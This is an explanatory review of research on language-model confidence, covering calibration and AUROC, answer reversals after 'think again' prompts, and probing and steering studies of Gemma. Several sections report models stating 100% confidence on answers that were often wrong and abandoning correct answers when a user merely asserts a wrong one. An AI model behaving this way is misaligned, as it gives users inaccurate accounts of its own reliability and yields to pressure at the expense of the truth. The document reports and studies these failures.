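# Do language models have a coherent sense of confidence, and does it matter for decisions?

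## What confidence and coherence mean for a language model

An answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is more useful when it comes with some idea of how likely it is to be right. In research on these models, "confidence" means an estimate of that likelihood. A user can ask the model for a number, or ask it to think again and see whether it keeps its answer. An engineer with access to the model's output can look up the probabilities the model assigned to its words. These methods often give different results for the same answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2024) tested three models in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* and concluded that current models have no internally coherent sense of confidence. Other researchers interpret similar evidence differently, partly because "confidence" and "coherent" each have several meanings.

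### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the process with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, perhaps "David". It then appends "David" to the question and runs the model again on the longer text, and this time it might draw "Fincher". A model's text is all generated this way, including its reply to "How sure are you?"

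The probabilities come from raw scores, one per token, which go by the name of logits. A formula called softmax converts them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability would rise to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. At temperatures near zero, the top token has almost all the probability, so the model gives the same answer almost every time, although Pawitan and Holmes still saw different answers on about 1% of questions at a temperature of 0. At very high temperatures,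 all tokens are about equally likely.

Users can move the probabilities at will by changing the temperature, which makes it awkward to treat them as the model's own confidence. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1.

### Four measures on one question

Suppose the model has answered "David Fincher". The most direct measure of its confidence is stated confidence, obtained by asking the model in a follow-up prompt how sure it is. Pawitan and Holmes asked for a score between 0 and 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a band of ten percentage points. If the model gives a score of 95, that number is generated text, chosen at random in the same way as the answer, so a second try may well produce 90.

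Token probability comes straight from the softmax. If "David" has a probability of 0.80 after the question and "Fincher" has 0.99 after "David", the whole answer has a probability of 0.80 × 0.99, or 0.79. Long answers tend to score low because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.89. Both figures apply to one particular wording, so they can be low even when nearly all of the model's probability goes to the same director, split among "David Fincher", "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher". They also depend on the text before the answer. In Kim and Kang's tests, the same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

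Asking the model to judge its own answer avoids the problem of wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and the model's own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and looked up the probability of each option. They call the result P(True). It is still a token probability, but the token now marks the whole answer as true. The model also assigns some probability to tokens that are neither option, so Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False". If "True" has probability 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, P(True) is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

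Sampling agreement measures confidence by asking the original question many times in separate sessions and counting how often each answer appears. In Keeling and Street's illustration, 95 replies of "David Fincher" out of 100 would suggest a confidence of about 95%. If Fincher came up 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, the figure would be 40%. The method requires judging which replies give the same answer, and Matta and colleagues, who drew 16 replies per question, used a language model for this. The measure is coarse when there are few replies (four allow only steps of 25 percentage points), and it means little at a temperature near zero, because the model then repeats even a wild guess.

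Measuring persistence takes only one more message. Pawitan and Holmes wrote "Please think again carefully" and noted whether the model kept its answer, presuming that a confident respondent would keep it and an unsure one would change it. One trial gives only a yes or a no, so calculating a rate of persistence takes a set of questions or repeated trials. The request may also hint that the answer was wrong, so they tried a more neutral wording too.

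### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge a confidence measure against a record of right and wrong answers. Take a model that has answered 100 questions and stated one of two confidences each time (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 65% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

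$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ the number of all answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of right answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the average confidence there. In the example, accuracy is 75% in the upper bin, 20 points below the stated 95%, and 60% in the lower bin, 5 points below the stated 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Both gaps run in the same direction, so this model is overconfident: its average confidence is 83% and its accuracy 69%. ECE alone would not reveal the direction, because the formula drops the sign.

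Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A tie counts as half a win, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives:

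$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

with $C^{+}$ for the confidence of the right answer and $C^{-}$ for that of the wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The model in the table wins outright in 34% of pairs and ties in 50%, which makes an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than a coin. Ties are common in practice. In tests by Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, one model gave a confidence of exactly 100 on more than 98% of the questions in a hard multiple-choice set.

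This model gets 69 of 100 questions right. If it instead reported 69% confidence every time, all its answers would fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE would be zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer would be tied. Matta and colleagues use this constant predictor to show that confidence can be calibrated on average and still be useless for deciding which answer to trust. The calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the model gets 90% right on the easy half and 48% on the hard half, a constant 69% is off by 21 percentage points on each half.

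A model can also fail in the opposite way. If it states 99% confidence for each of its 69 right answers and 98% for each of its 31 wrong ones, it has a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of about 0.30. Someone who knew this pattern could use the stated confidence to tell every right answer from every wrong one, but it is far too high to take at face value.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than a low AUROC. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that refitting a single temperature was the simplest remedy for miscalibrated networks and often the most effective. Kadavath and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that steers a model towards replies people rate highly. The model looked badly miscalibrated, and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed that on three evaluations. But when there are only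 two options, such as True and False, changing the temperature cannot change the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same.

If a confidence signal discriminates poorly between correct and wrong answers, using it to filter out errors also discards many correct answers, even when the signal is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature, for a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the correct ones.

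Researchers disagree about which property to report. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and sampling agreement changes in coarse steps. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount, and argues that a ranking is less useful in deployment than calibrated confidences. The choice depends on the use. An editor who will check the least certain tenth of a model's answers needs only the ranking, but a doctor weighing a 70% chance against the harm of a wrong treatment needs that figure to be accurate.

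AUROC can also mislead, as *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows with an example of two questions and ten answers to each. On the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. On the hard question, one answer is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but only 0.5 within each question, because the confidence separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help pick the right answer to either.

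### What "coherent" can mean

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the truth. Coherence is how consistent a model's confidences are with each other and with what it does, and the word has at least four uses in this debate.

- Probabilistic coherence means that some single probability function could produce the whole set of confidences. A model that gives 70% to Fincher and 60% to Tarantino as the sole director of the same film fails, because the two cannot add up to 130%.
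- Prompt stability means that confidence stays put when the wording changes and the evidence does not. A model fails if it gives 90% to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and 60% to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"
- Agreement between measures means that stated confidence, token probability, sampling agreement and persistence rise and fall together. A model fails if it states 95% for the answers it would repeat in 40 of 100 samples and 60% for those it would repeat in 95.
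- Action consistency means betting, abstaining or seeking help as the model's own confidence would recommend. A model fails if it states 90% and then turns down a bet that wins a dollar if the answer is right and loses a dollar if it is wrong, when the only aim is to win money.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The constant predictor is perfectly stable under rewording, but if it also gives 69% to every rival answer, it breaks the laws of probability. It is harder for a model to obey those laws and fail the stability test, because two wordings of one question express the same proposition, and a single probability function would have to give them the same value. Matta and colleagues still test the two separately, reasoning that a shift with wording may come from how confidence is measured and so doesn't settle whether anything underneath is incoherent.

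Disputes about whether models are coherent often depend on which of these four senses people mean. Pawitan and Holmes base their verdict on two findings, that persistence changes with the wording of the prompt and that stated confidence scores are well above accuracy. The first is a failure of prompt stability. The second, overconfidence, is not incoherence in any of the four senses, because a model could be 20 points too sure of every answer, in every wording and on every measure, and act on that confidence consistently. Similarly, evidence that models act on their confidence would not rebut a finding that the same confidences break the laws of probability.

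### The competing readings

Pawitan and Holmes take the evidence to show that current models have no coherent sense of confidence. A more favourable reading is that a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works, carry a real confidence signal that its stated confidence reflects poorly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that models compute such a signal while answering and retrieve it when a prompt asks for it. Kumaran argues for several signals with different functions, with token probability tracking whether the answer is correct and stated confidence tracking whether the model will later commit to the answer or abstain. Keeling and Street doubt that the measurements can settle the matter, since a model might have credences (degrees of belief that are real states of the system) that every current technique fails to track.

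## The case that models have no coherent sense of confidence

Pawitan and Holmes examined how confident language models are in their own reasoning and whether that confidence goes with being right. They found that it did to some extent, but other results led them to conclude that the models have no coherent sense of confidence.

### Models, questions and prompts

The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both from OpenAI, and Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI. All three answered three sets of questions:

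- 187 questions on causal judgement, which give a short story and ask, for example, whether one event in it caused another. The answer is yes or no.
- 250 questions on formal fallacies, which give an argument in words and ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises. An invented example: everyone who likes tea likes rain, Ana likes rain, so Ana likes tea. The answer is "invalid", since Ana could like rain without liking tea.
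- 46 puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics.

Someone guessing on the 250 formal fallacies questions would get about half right, and would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. The two GPT models scored 62% and 66%, so they did better than guessing, but they still got at least a third of the questions wrong. There are too few puzzles for fine comparisons, because each one changes the score by two percentage points.

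After each answer, the model received one of three prompts to reconsider. The simple prompt was "Please think again carefully", and the second was a more neutral alternative. The third, the post-confidence prompt, required the model to state its confidence before reconsidering. This changes more than the tone, because the model then reconsiders with its own stated confidence, such as 95%, already in the conversation.

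Besides the confidence score, Pawitan and Holmes asked the models for betting odds on their answers, and they compared the scores with token probabilities.

### Changes of mind

On the formal fallacies, the simple prompt led the three models to change 18%, 88% and 98% of their first answers. Random variation between runs can't explain these changes, because repeating a question at temperature 0 gave a different answer only about 1% of the time.

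Nor can ordinary uncertainty account for the two high figures. Suppose a model forgot its first answer and drew a new one, with the same probability $p$ of saying "valid" each time. The chance that the two answers differ is

$$P(\text{change}) = 2p(1-p)$$

which is largest when $p$ is 0.5, and even then it is only 50%. A model that changes 88% or 98% of its answers is therefore doing something other than deciding again. It is reversing itself, most likely because it treats the request as a sign that the first answer was wrong. People can react in the same way when a teacher says "think again".

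Reversing nearly every answer is a bad policy for a model that started out better than chance. When each question has only two possible answers, a model that changes 98% of its answers ends up with an accuracy within two percentage points of the share it first got wrong. A model that began with 65% right would finish with between 33% and 37% right, which is worse than chance. In the study, the second answers were often less accurate overall than the first.

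The effect of wording was clearest in Mistral's answers on causal judgement. It kept 13% of its first answers (about 24 of 187) after the simple prompt and 98% (about 183) after the post-confidence prompt, though the stories were the same and neither prompt added facts about them. If persistence measures confidence, Mistral was unsure of most of its answers under the simple prompt and sure of nearly all of them under the post-confidence prompt.

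This failure of prompt stability is the best evidence in the study for incoherence. The prompts differ in more than wording, though, because the post-confidence prompt leaves a confidence score in the conversation and the simple prompt doesn't. Mistral may have been keeping its answers consistent with the score it had just written. That would still be odd if its persistence came from how sure it was of the answer.

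### Kept answers were more often right

Pawitan and Holmes still found a positive correlation between a model keeping its initial answer when asked to think again and that answer being correct, so an initial answer the model kept deserved more trust than one it changed.

The answers a model keeps can be more likely to be right than the ones it changes, even when reconsidering lowers its overall accuracy. In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. When asked to think again, it keeps 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and changes 40, of which 22 had been right. The kept answers are 80% right, while only 55% of the changed answers had been right, so persistence helps identify right answers. But the changes turn 22 right answers into wrong ones and only 18 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

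In general, if a model changes a share $c$ of its answers to two-option questions, and a share $w$ of those had been right, its accuracy moves by

$$\Delta = c\,(1 - 2w)$$

Accuracy falls whenever more than half of the answers a model abandons were right. To gain from reconsidering, a model has to change mainly the answers that are more likely wrong than right. Doubting its weaker answers slightly more than its strong ones is not enough. The models in the study had a strong enough signal to produce the correlation, but it was often too weak to identify which answers to change.

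A user could still exploit the pattern by asking the model to reconsider, then trusting the first answer more if the model keeps it and ignoring the new answer if it doesn't. How much this helps depends on the prompt. If a prompt leads the model to keep 98% of its answers, or only 2%, almost all of them fall into the same group, so the user learns little about which ones to trust more.

### Scores of 100

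Both GPT models gave every answer on the formal fallacies a confidence of 100. Their accuracies were 62% and 66%, so their expected calibration errors were 0.38 and 0.34. The AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any constant score.

The models' confidence scores also conflict with how often they changed their answers. Only one of the three models changed as few as 18% of its answers on these questions, so at least one of the two GPT models changed 88% or more when asked to think again. Yet that model gave every answer on the same questions the highest possible confidence score.

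Asking about bets is an old way of measuring belief, and it gives a check on the score. Someone who is 80% sure should regard it as fair to risk four dollars to win one. More generally, risking $a$ to win $b$ is fair when

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where $p$ is the probability of winning. A coherent respondent could therefore turn a score into odds by arithmetic. The models' replies to the betting question were confused. This is weaker evidence than the scores themselves, since plenty of people who have a reasonable sense of how sure they are also get muddled when they have to put it as odds.

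No finite odds match a confidence of 100%, so a respondent who really held it should accept any bet on the answer, including one that risks 99 dollars to win one. A model with 62% accuracy that took this bet on each of the 250 formal fallacies questions would win 155 times and lose 95 times, for a net loss of 9,250 dollars.

Pawitan and Holmes found that token probability only partly explained the confidence scores that models stated. The scores therefore may not be a rough translation of token probability, which would have given them a single source. On the formal fallacies, the GPT models' scores did not vary, so there were no differences for token probability to explain. Elsewhere, the partial link leaves room for other influences, such as the wording of the request or a habit of giving high numbers.

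### The argument from these results

Pawitan and Holmes state their conclusion in a sentence, resting it on the effects of prompting and on overconfidence. Written out with the steps that the sentence leaves implicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model with an internally coherent sense of confidence would keep or drop an answer according to how sure of it the model was, whatever the wording of the request to reconsider.
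2. In the tests, persistence depended heavily on the prompt.
3. A model with such a sense would also give confidence scores that roughly matched how often it was right.
4. In the tests, scores were far above accuracy.
5. So current models have no internally coherent sense of confidence.

Premises 2 and 4 are findings, and premises 1 and 3 connect them to the conclusion. Most of the later disagreement is about premises 1 and 3. The weak link between the scores and token probability also supports the argument, though it isn't one of the stated premises, because it removes the most obvious candidate for a hidden quantity that the scores might reflect.

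On the least charitable reading of the results, the models have no underlying confidence to misreport, and "100" and "I have reconsidered, and the answer is no" are just text that suits the prompts.

Pawitan and Holmes suggest that this incoherence may come from next-word prediction, the basic operation of these models. In ordinary writing, a person told to think again has often made a mistake, and a correction often follows. A model that has learned to continue such text could produce a correction without finding anything wrong with its answer. Similarly, a confident-sounding answer is usually followed by a confident-sounding number.

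There is some evidence, however, that next-word prediction is not to blame for overconfidence. Chat models get further training after they have learned to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models before and after this stage and traces the root causes of overconfidence to the later training. Kadavath and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since the model they had to recalibrate had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. If this is right, prediction alone may produce better-calibrated models than the ones people chat with, and next-word prediction explains the reversals better than it explains the scores.

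### Caveats and newer models

Pawitan and Holmes note that their models gave brief answers. A model that writes out its reasoning has more text to work from when it answers and when it reconsiders, so its accuracy and its changes of answer might differ. They also note that the models may have seen some of the questions in training. That would probably have made the first answers more accurate than the models' reasoning alone would have, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be wider on new questions. It would also make the reversals more surprising, since a memorised answer would presumably be harder to dislodge.

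The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Pawitan and Holmes acknowledge that later models could overcome this fault, perhaps by using more complex inference than next-word prediction. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study on newer models.

The finding that models change their answers when challenged has held up fairly well. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" over nine further turns. On maths word problems, repeating "Think again" lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point, and that of OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano from 30.3% to 24.6%. When they instead repeated the question itself to Gemini nine times, without asking it to reconsider, accuracy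 moved by no more than 2.8 points, so the request to reconsider caused most of Gemini's drop.

He and colleagues also calculated where this process would end if it went on indefinitely. They treated each turn as a step between two states, right and wrong, with a probability $p_{TF}$ that a right answer turns wrong and $p_{FT}$ that a wrong one turns right. In the long run accuracy settles at

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\infty} = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

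wherever it started. For example, a model that spoils 10% of its right answers and repairs 5% of its wrong ones at each turn will drift towards 33%. On the maths problems, the long-run figure averaged about 12 points below first-turn accuracy for Gemini and 6.6 points below for GPT-4.1-nano. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions where GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10%, its accuracy rose by about 2 points instead. He and colleagues think this may be due to random switching, which helps when nearly all the first answers are wrong. It would be a mistake to take the rise for insight.

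GPT-4o appears in both studies, and it was much steadier in the later one. He and colleagues combined "Think again" with a reworded question and let the model reason in writing. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 88.6% to 86.1% at worst. After "You are wrong", it fell from 89.5% to 84.1%. These questions were easier for GPT-4o than the formal fallacies, so written reasoning may not fully explain the improvement. With the same kind of prompts, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on maths problems fell from 81.6% to 72.5% after "Think again", and from 80.4% to 50.0% after "You are wrong".

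The steadying effect of the post-confidence prompt does not seem to be general. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested models under several rounds of persuasion and, in one condition, asked them to give a confidence from 0 to 5 along with the answer. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, this made the models less likely to keep their answers. The effect varied widely even within one dataset, where resistance to persuasion fell by 67.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and rose by 38.1 for a small Llama model. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because persuasion supplies arguments and a bare "think again" does not. But together they make it hard to believe that stating a confidence score reliably commits a model to its answer. In the same persuasion tests, answers with lower initial confidence were easier to overturn, as one would expect if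 the scores were meaningful.

Much newer models still give up correct answers under pressure, though how often they do so varies widely. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on questions about shapes, space and physics in computer-generated images. When a user asserted a wrong answer without giving a reason, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned was between 6.18 and 72.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than in a control where the user asserted nothing.

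A model that rarely abandons its answers may still be poor at identifying its mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest correct answers, but it also made the fewest useful corrections. Grok 4.6 was almost as firm and corrected itself considerably more often. In a separate test, Jawaid and colleagues showed each model answers attributed to other models. When the answers were real, all ten models corrected some of their mistakes, and five showed no measurable increase in abandoned correct answers. When the answers came from three invented peers who all agreed with each other, every model gave up more correct answers. A coherent respondent might do the same, since unanimous disagreement from three peers is a fair reason for doubt if one doesn't know they are invented. An unsupported assertion from one user is a much weaker reason, and a loss of 72.8 points is hard to defend as a sensible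 response to it.

Some evidence supports the hope that more complex inference can reduce overconfidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with counterparts that don't, across six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and the study attributes the gain to their slow thinking. However, a model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be overconfident.

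*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate, before attempting a coding task, how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models' estimates were typically no more accurate, although Claude models showed an improving trend. The reasoning models had their reasoning switched off so that they would commit to an estimate in advance, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they could estimate with time to think. Several models also became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, even though they had more evidence about their progress than at the start.

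*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models gave higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers supplied by a user. The tests mostly used openly downloadable models but also included GPT-5.2. The difference could be coherent, since the source of an answer can be evidence of whether it is right, and a model might have grounds for trusting itself over a user. But the extra confidence went to wrong answers as well as right ones. Having the model rate the answer as an observer, separately from writing it, reduced the overconfidence without any change to the model.

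## The view that a real internal signal is poorly reported

If casting a model as an observer makes it less overconfident, its usual scores may not reflect all the information it has about its own accuracy. Some researchers think that, in general, a model's activations contain a usable estimate of whether an answer is right, but its stated confidence conveys that estimate badly. The scores of 100 that Pawitan and Holmes recorded would then show a fault in the reporting, but would not settle whether the model had an internal estimate to report.

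### From self-checks to probes

Kadavath and colleagues gave this view early support in 2022, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The P(True) values were reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples of the task, but without examples they were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

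The same team trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, a prediction they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. On tasks it had not been trained on, the AUROC ranged from 0.928 for arithmetic down to 0.606 for story completion, and calibration was often poor.

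A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, but the effect was small, so general difficulty may account for much of the signal.

Later researchers often read the activations directly with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict, for example, whether an answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes with stated confidence in open models and found the probes better in all three domains it tested. On factual recall and logical reasoning, their AUROC was higher by 0.09 to 0.15. Probes were also better calibrated with activations from after the solution than from before it, so information about correctness seems to build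 up while the model answers. However, a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the stated confidence changes.

### Two accounts of when confidence arises

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, a DeepMind model whose weights anyone can download. They showed it a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to pick one of ten confidence phrases without any reasoning. Gemma had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence was moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

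The study compared two hypotheses about when a model works out its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model does so only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted.

The two are testable because a language model's activations at any token depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the prompt, the answer ended with a line break. More than a hundred tokens of instructions about confidence followed, then a final colon, after which Gemma had to give its phrase. If the activations at the line break already contain a confidence signal that shapes the later report, the model must have computed that signal before the request.

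The prompt's opening line told the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, which might itself lead it to evaluate that answer. The experiments can show that the signal comes before the request, but they are therefore weaker evidence that a model evaluates every answer in ordinary conversation.

### The interventions in Gemma

Gemma processes each token in 62 successive stages, called layers, so the researchers could locate a signal by layer as well as by token. They used the token just after the line break as a control.

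They began with steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations. To find the pattern, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply be one between right and wrong answers. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{v} = \mu(\mathcal{H}) - \mu(\mathcal{L}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

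where $\mu(\mathcal{H})$ and $\mu(\mathcal{L})$ are the two averages, $\mathbf{r}$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the pattern at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the control token or at the last token before the answer.

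We would expect this order, with the line break first and the colon later, if the model stores a confidence and then retrieves it. A defender of the just-in-time hypothesis could reply that steering at the line break only altered information about the answer, which the model later used to compute its confidence. The remaining experiments make that reply harder to defend.

Patching tests whether the activations at one token are enough to restore the report. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's input with an average over other answers, which left Gemma nothing specific to evaluate, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer and calculated

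$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

with $M$ for the stated confidence in each condition. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, against −1.4% for the control token. If confidence had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly everything, but this is unsurprising, because the model produces its phrase directly from the activations there.

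Noising tests whether the model's confidence report depends on a given token. The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the reports, while the same change at the control token had no effect.

The swapping experiment replaced the activations at the line break of a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to another question. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers of similar confidence, which controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations would cause. If the line break had held only the content of the answer, the direction of the change should not have depended on the confidence of the answer that supplied the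 new activations.

The last experiment blocked attention, the operation by which a token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the final colon's activations must draw on those of the question and answer. Blocking that route changed about 10% of the reports, no more than blocking a control route did. With a much shorter prompt, blocking the route from the line break to the colon changed up to 21% of the reports. Blocking the route from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers, again indicating that information passes from the answer through the line break to the report.

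With the full prompt, however, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information passed through the many tokens in between. As evidence, they found that blocking all later tokens from attending to the line break changed 20% of the reports. Blocking every token from attending to the answer changed 70%, which fell to 40% when the line break could still attend to it. The line break is therefore an important route for confidence, but much of the information takes other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant mechanism and allow for others.

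### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict Gemma's stated confidence from its activations. Probes trained on activations at the line break explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence (an R² of 0.75). Probes trained on the last token before the answer, from which Gemma produces the answer's first token, explained only about 20%.

The difference is relevant to a debate in neuroscience about human and animal confidence. On a first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that drove the decision. A language model's stated confidence would then be a translation of token probability. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the decision, using partly different information. Only a second-order system can detect that an answer is probably wrong after committing to it, because in a first-order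 system whatever favoured the wrong answer also raises confidence in it.

The results favour the second-order account. Steering, patching and noising at the token before the answer left stated confidence unchanged. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. In the same kind of regression, activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%. This would explain how the scores could reflect an internal signal and still be only partly linked to token probability, as Pawitan and Holmes found.

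But a separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Second-order confidence can also be biased. People tend to inflate their confidence in an option once they have chosen it, and models' extra confidence in their own answers looks similar.

### Evidence that the report is faulty

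Gemma 3 27B used most of the confidence scale, but smaller models often do not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence scores to 97.7% of its answers, though only 57.2% were right, and the scores had an AUROC of 0.554. Two measures of the model's computation separated right answers from wrong ones much better. On the same answers, the spread of the model's probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.805.

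Cacioli then tried to train the model to report its confidence better. He had it answer each training question ten times and used the share of right answers as the confidence it should state. His first attempt, which was preregistered, lowered the AUROC. He had kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. When he included the rest, the AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance.

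The improvement came after the planned test had failed, so it needs replication. The retrained model also gave almost every answer a score of either 5% or 95%, and it got fewer trivia questions right than before. Training on thousands of graded answers may have taught it a new way to judge answers rather than helped it report a signal it already had.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar gap in Qwen2-VL-2B. The model had to name the food in photographs, some of which Ferdous had blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On heavily blurred photos, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.96 for token probability. The samples are very small, with about seven errors among 100 blurred photos and one among 100 clean ones, so the exact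 figures mean little.

In severe darkness, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence was still 0.87 and its token probability fell by less than 0.06. The AUROC of token probability was 0.62, which was not reliably different from chance. Better reporting could not have helped much there, because the output probabilities held little information about whether an answer was correct.

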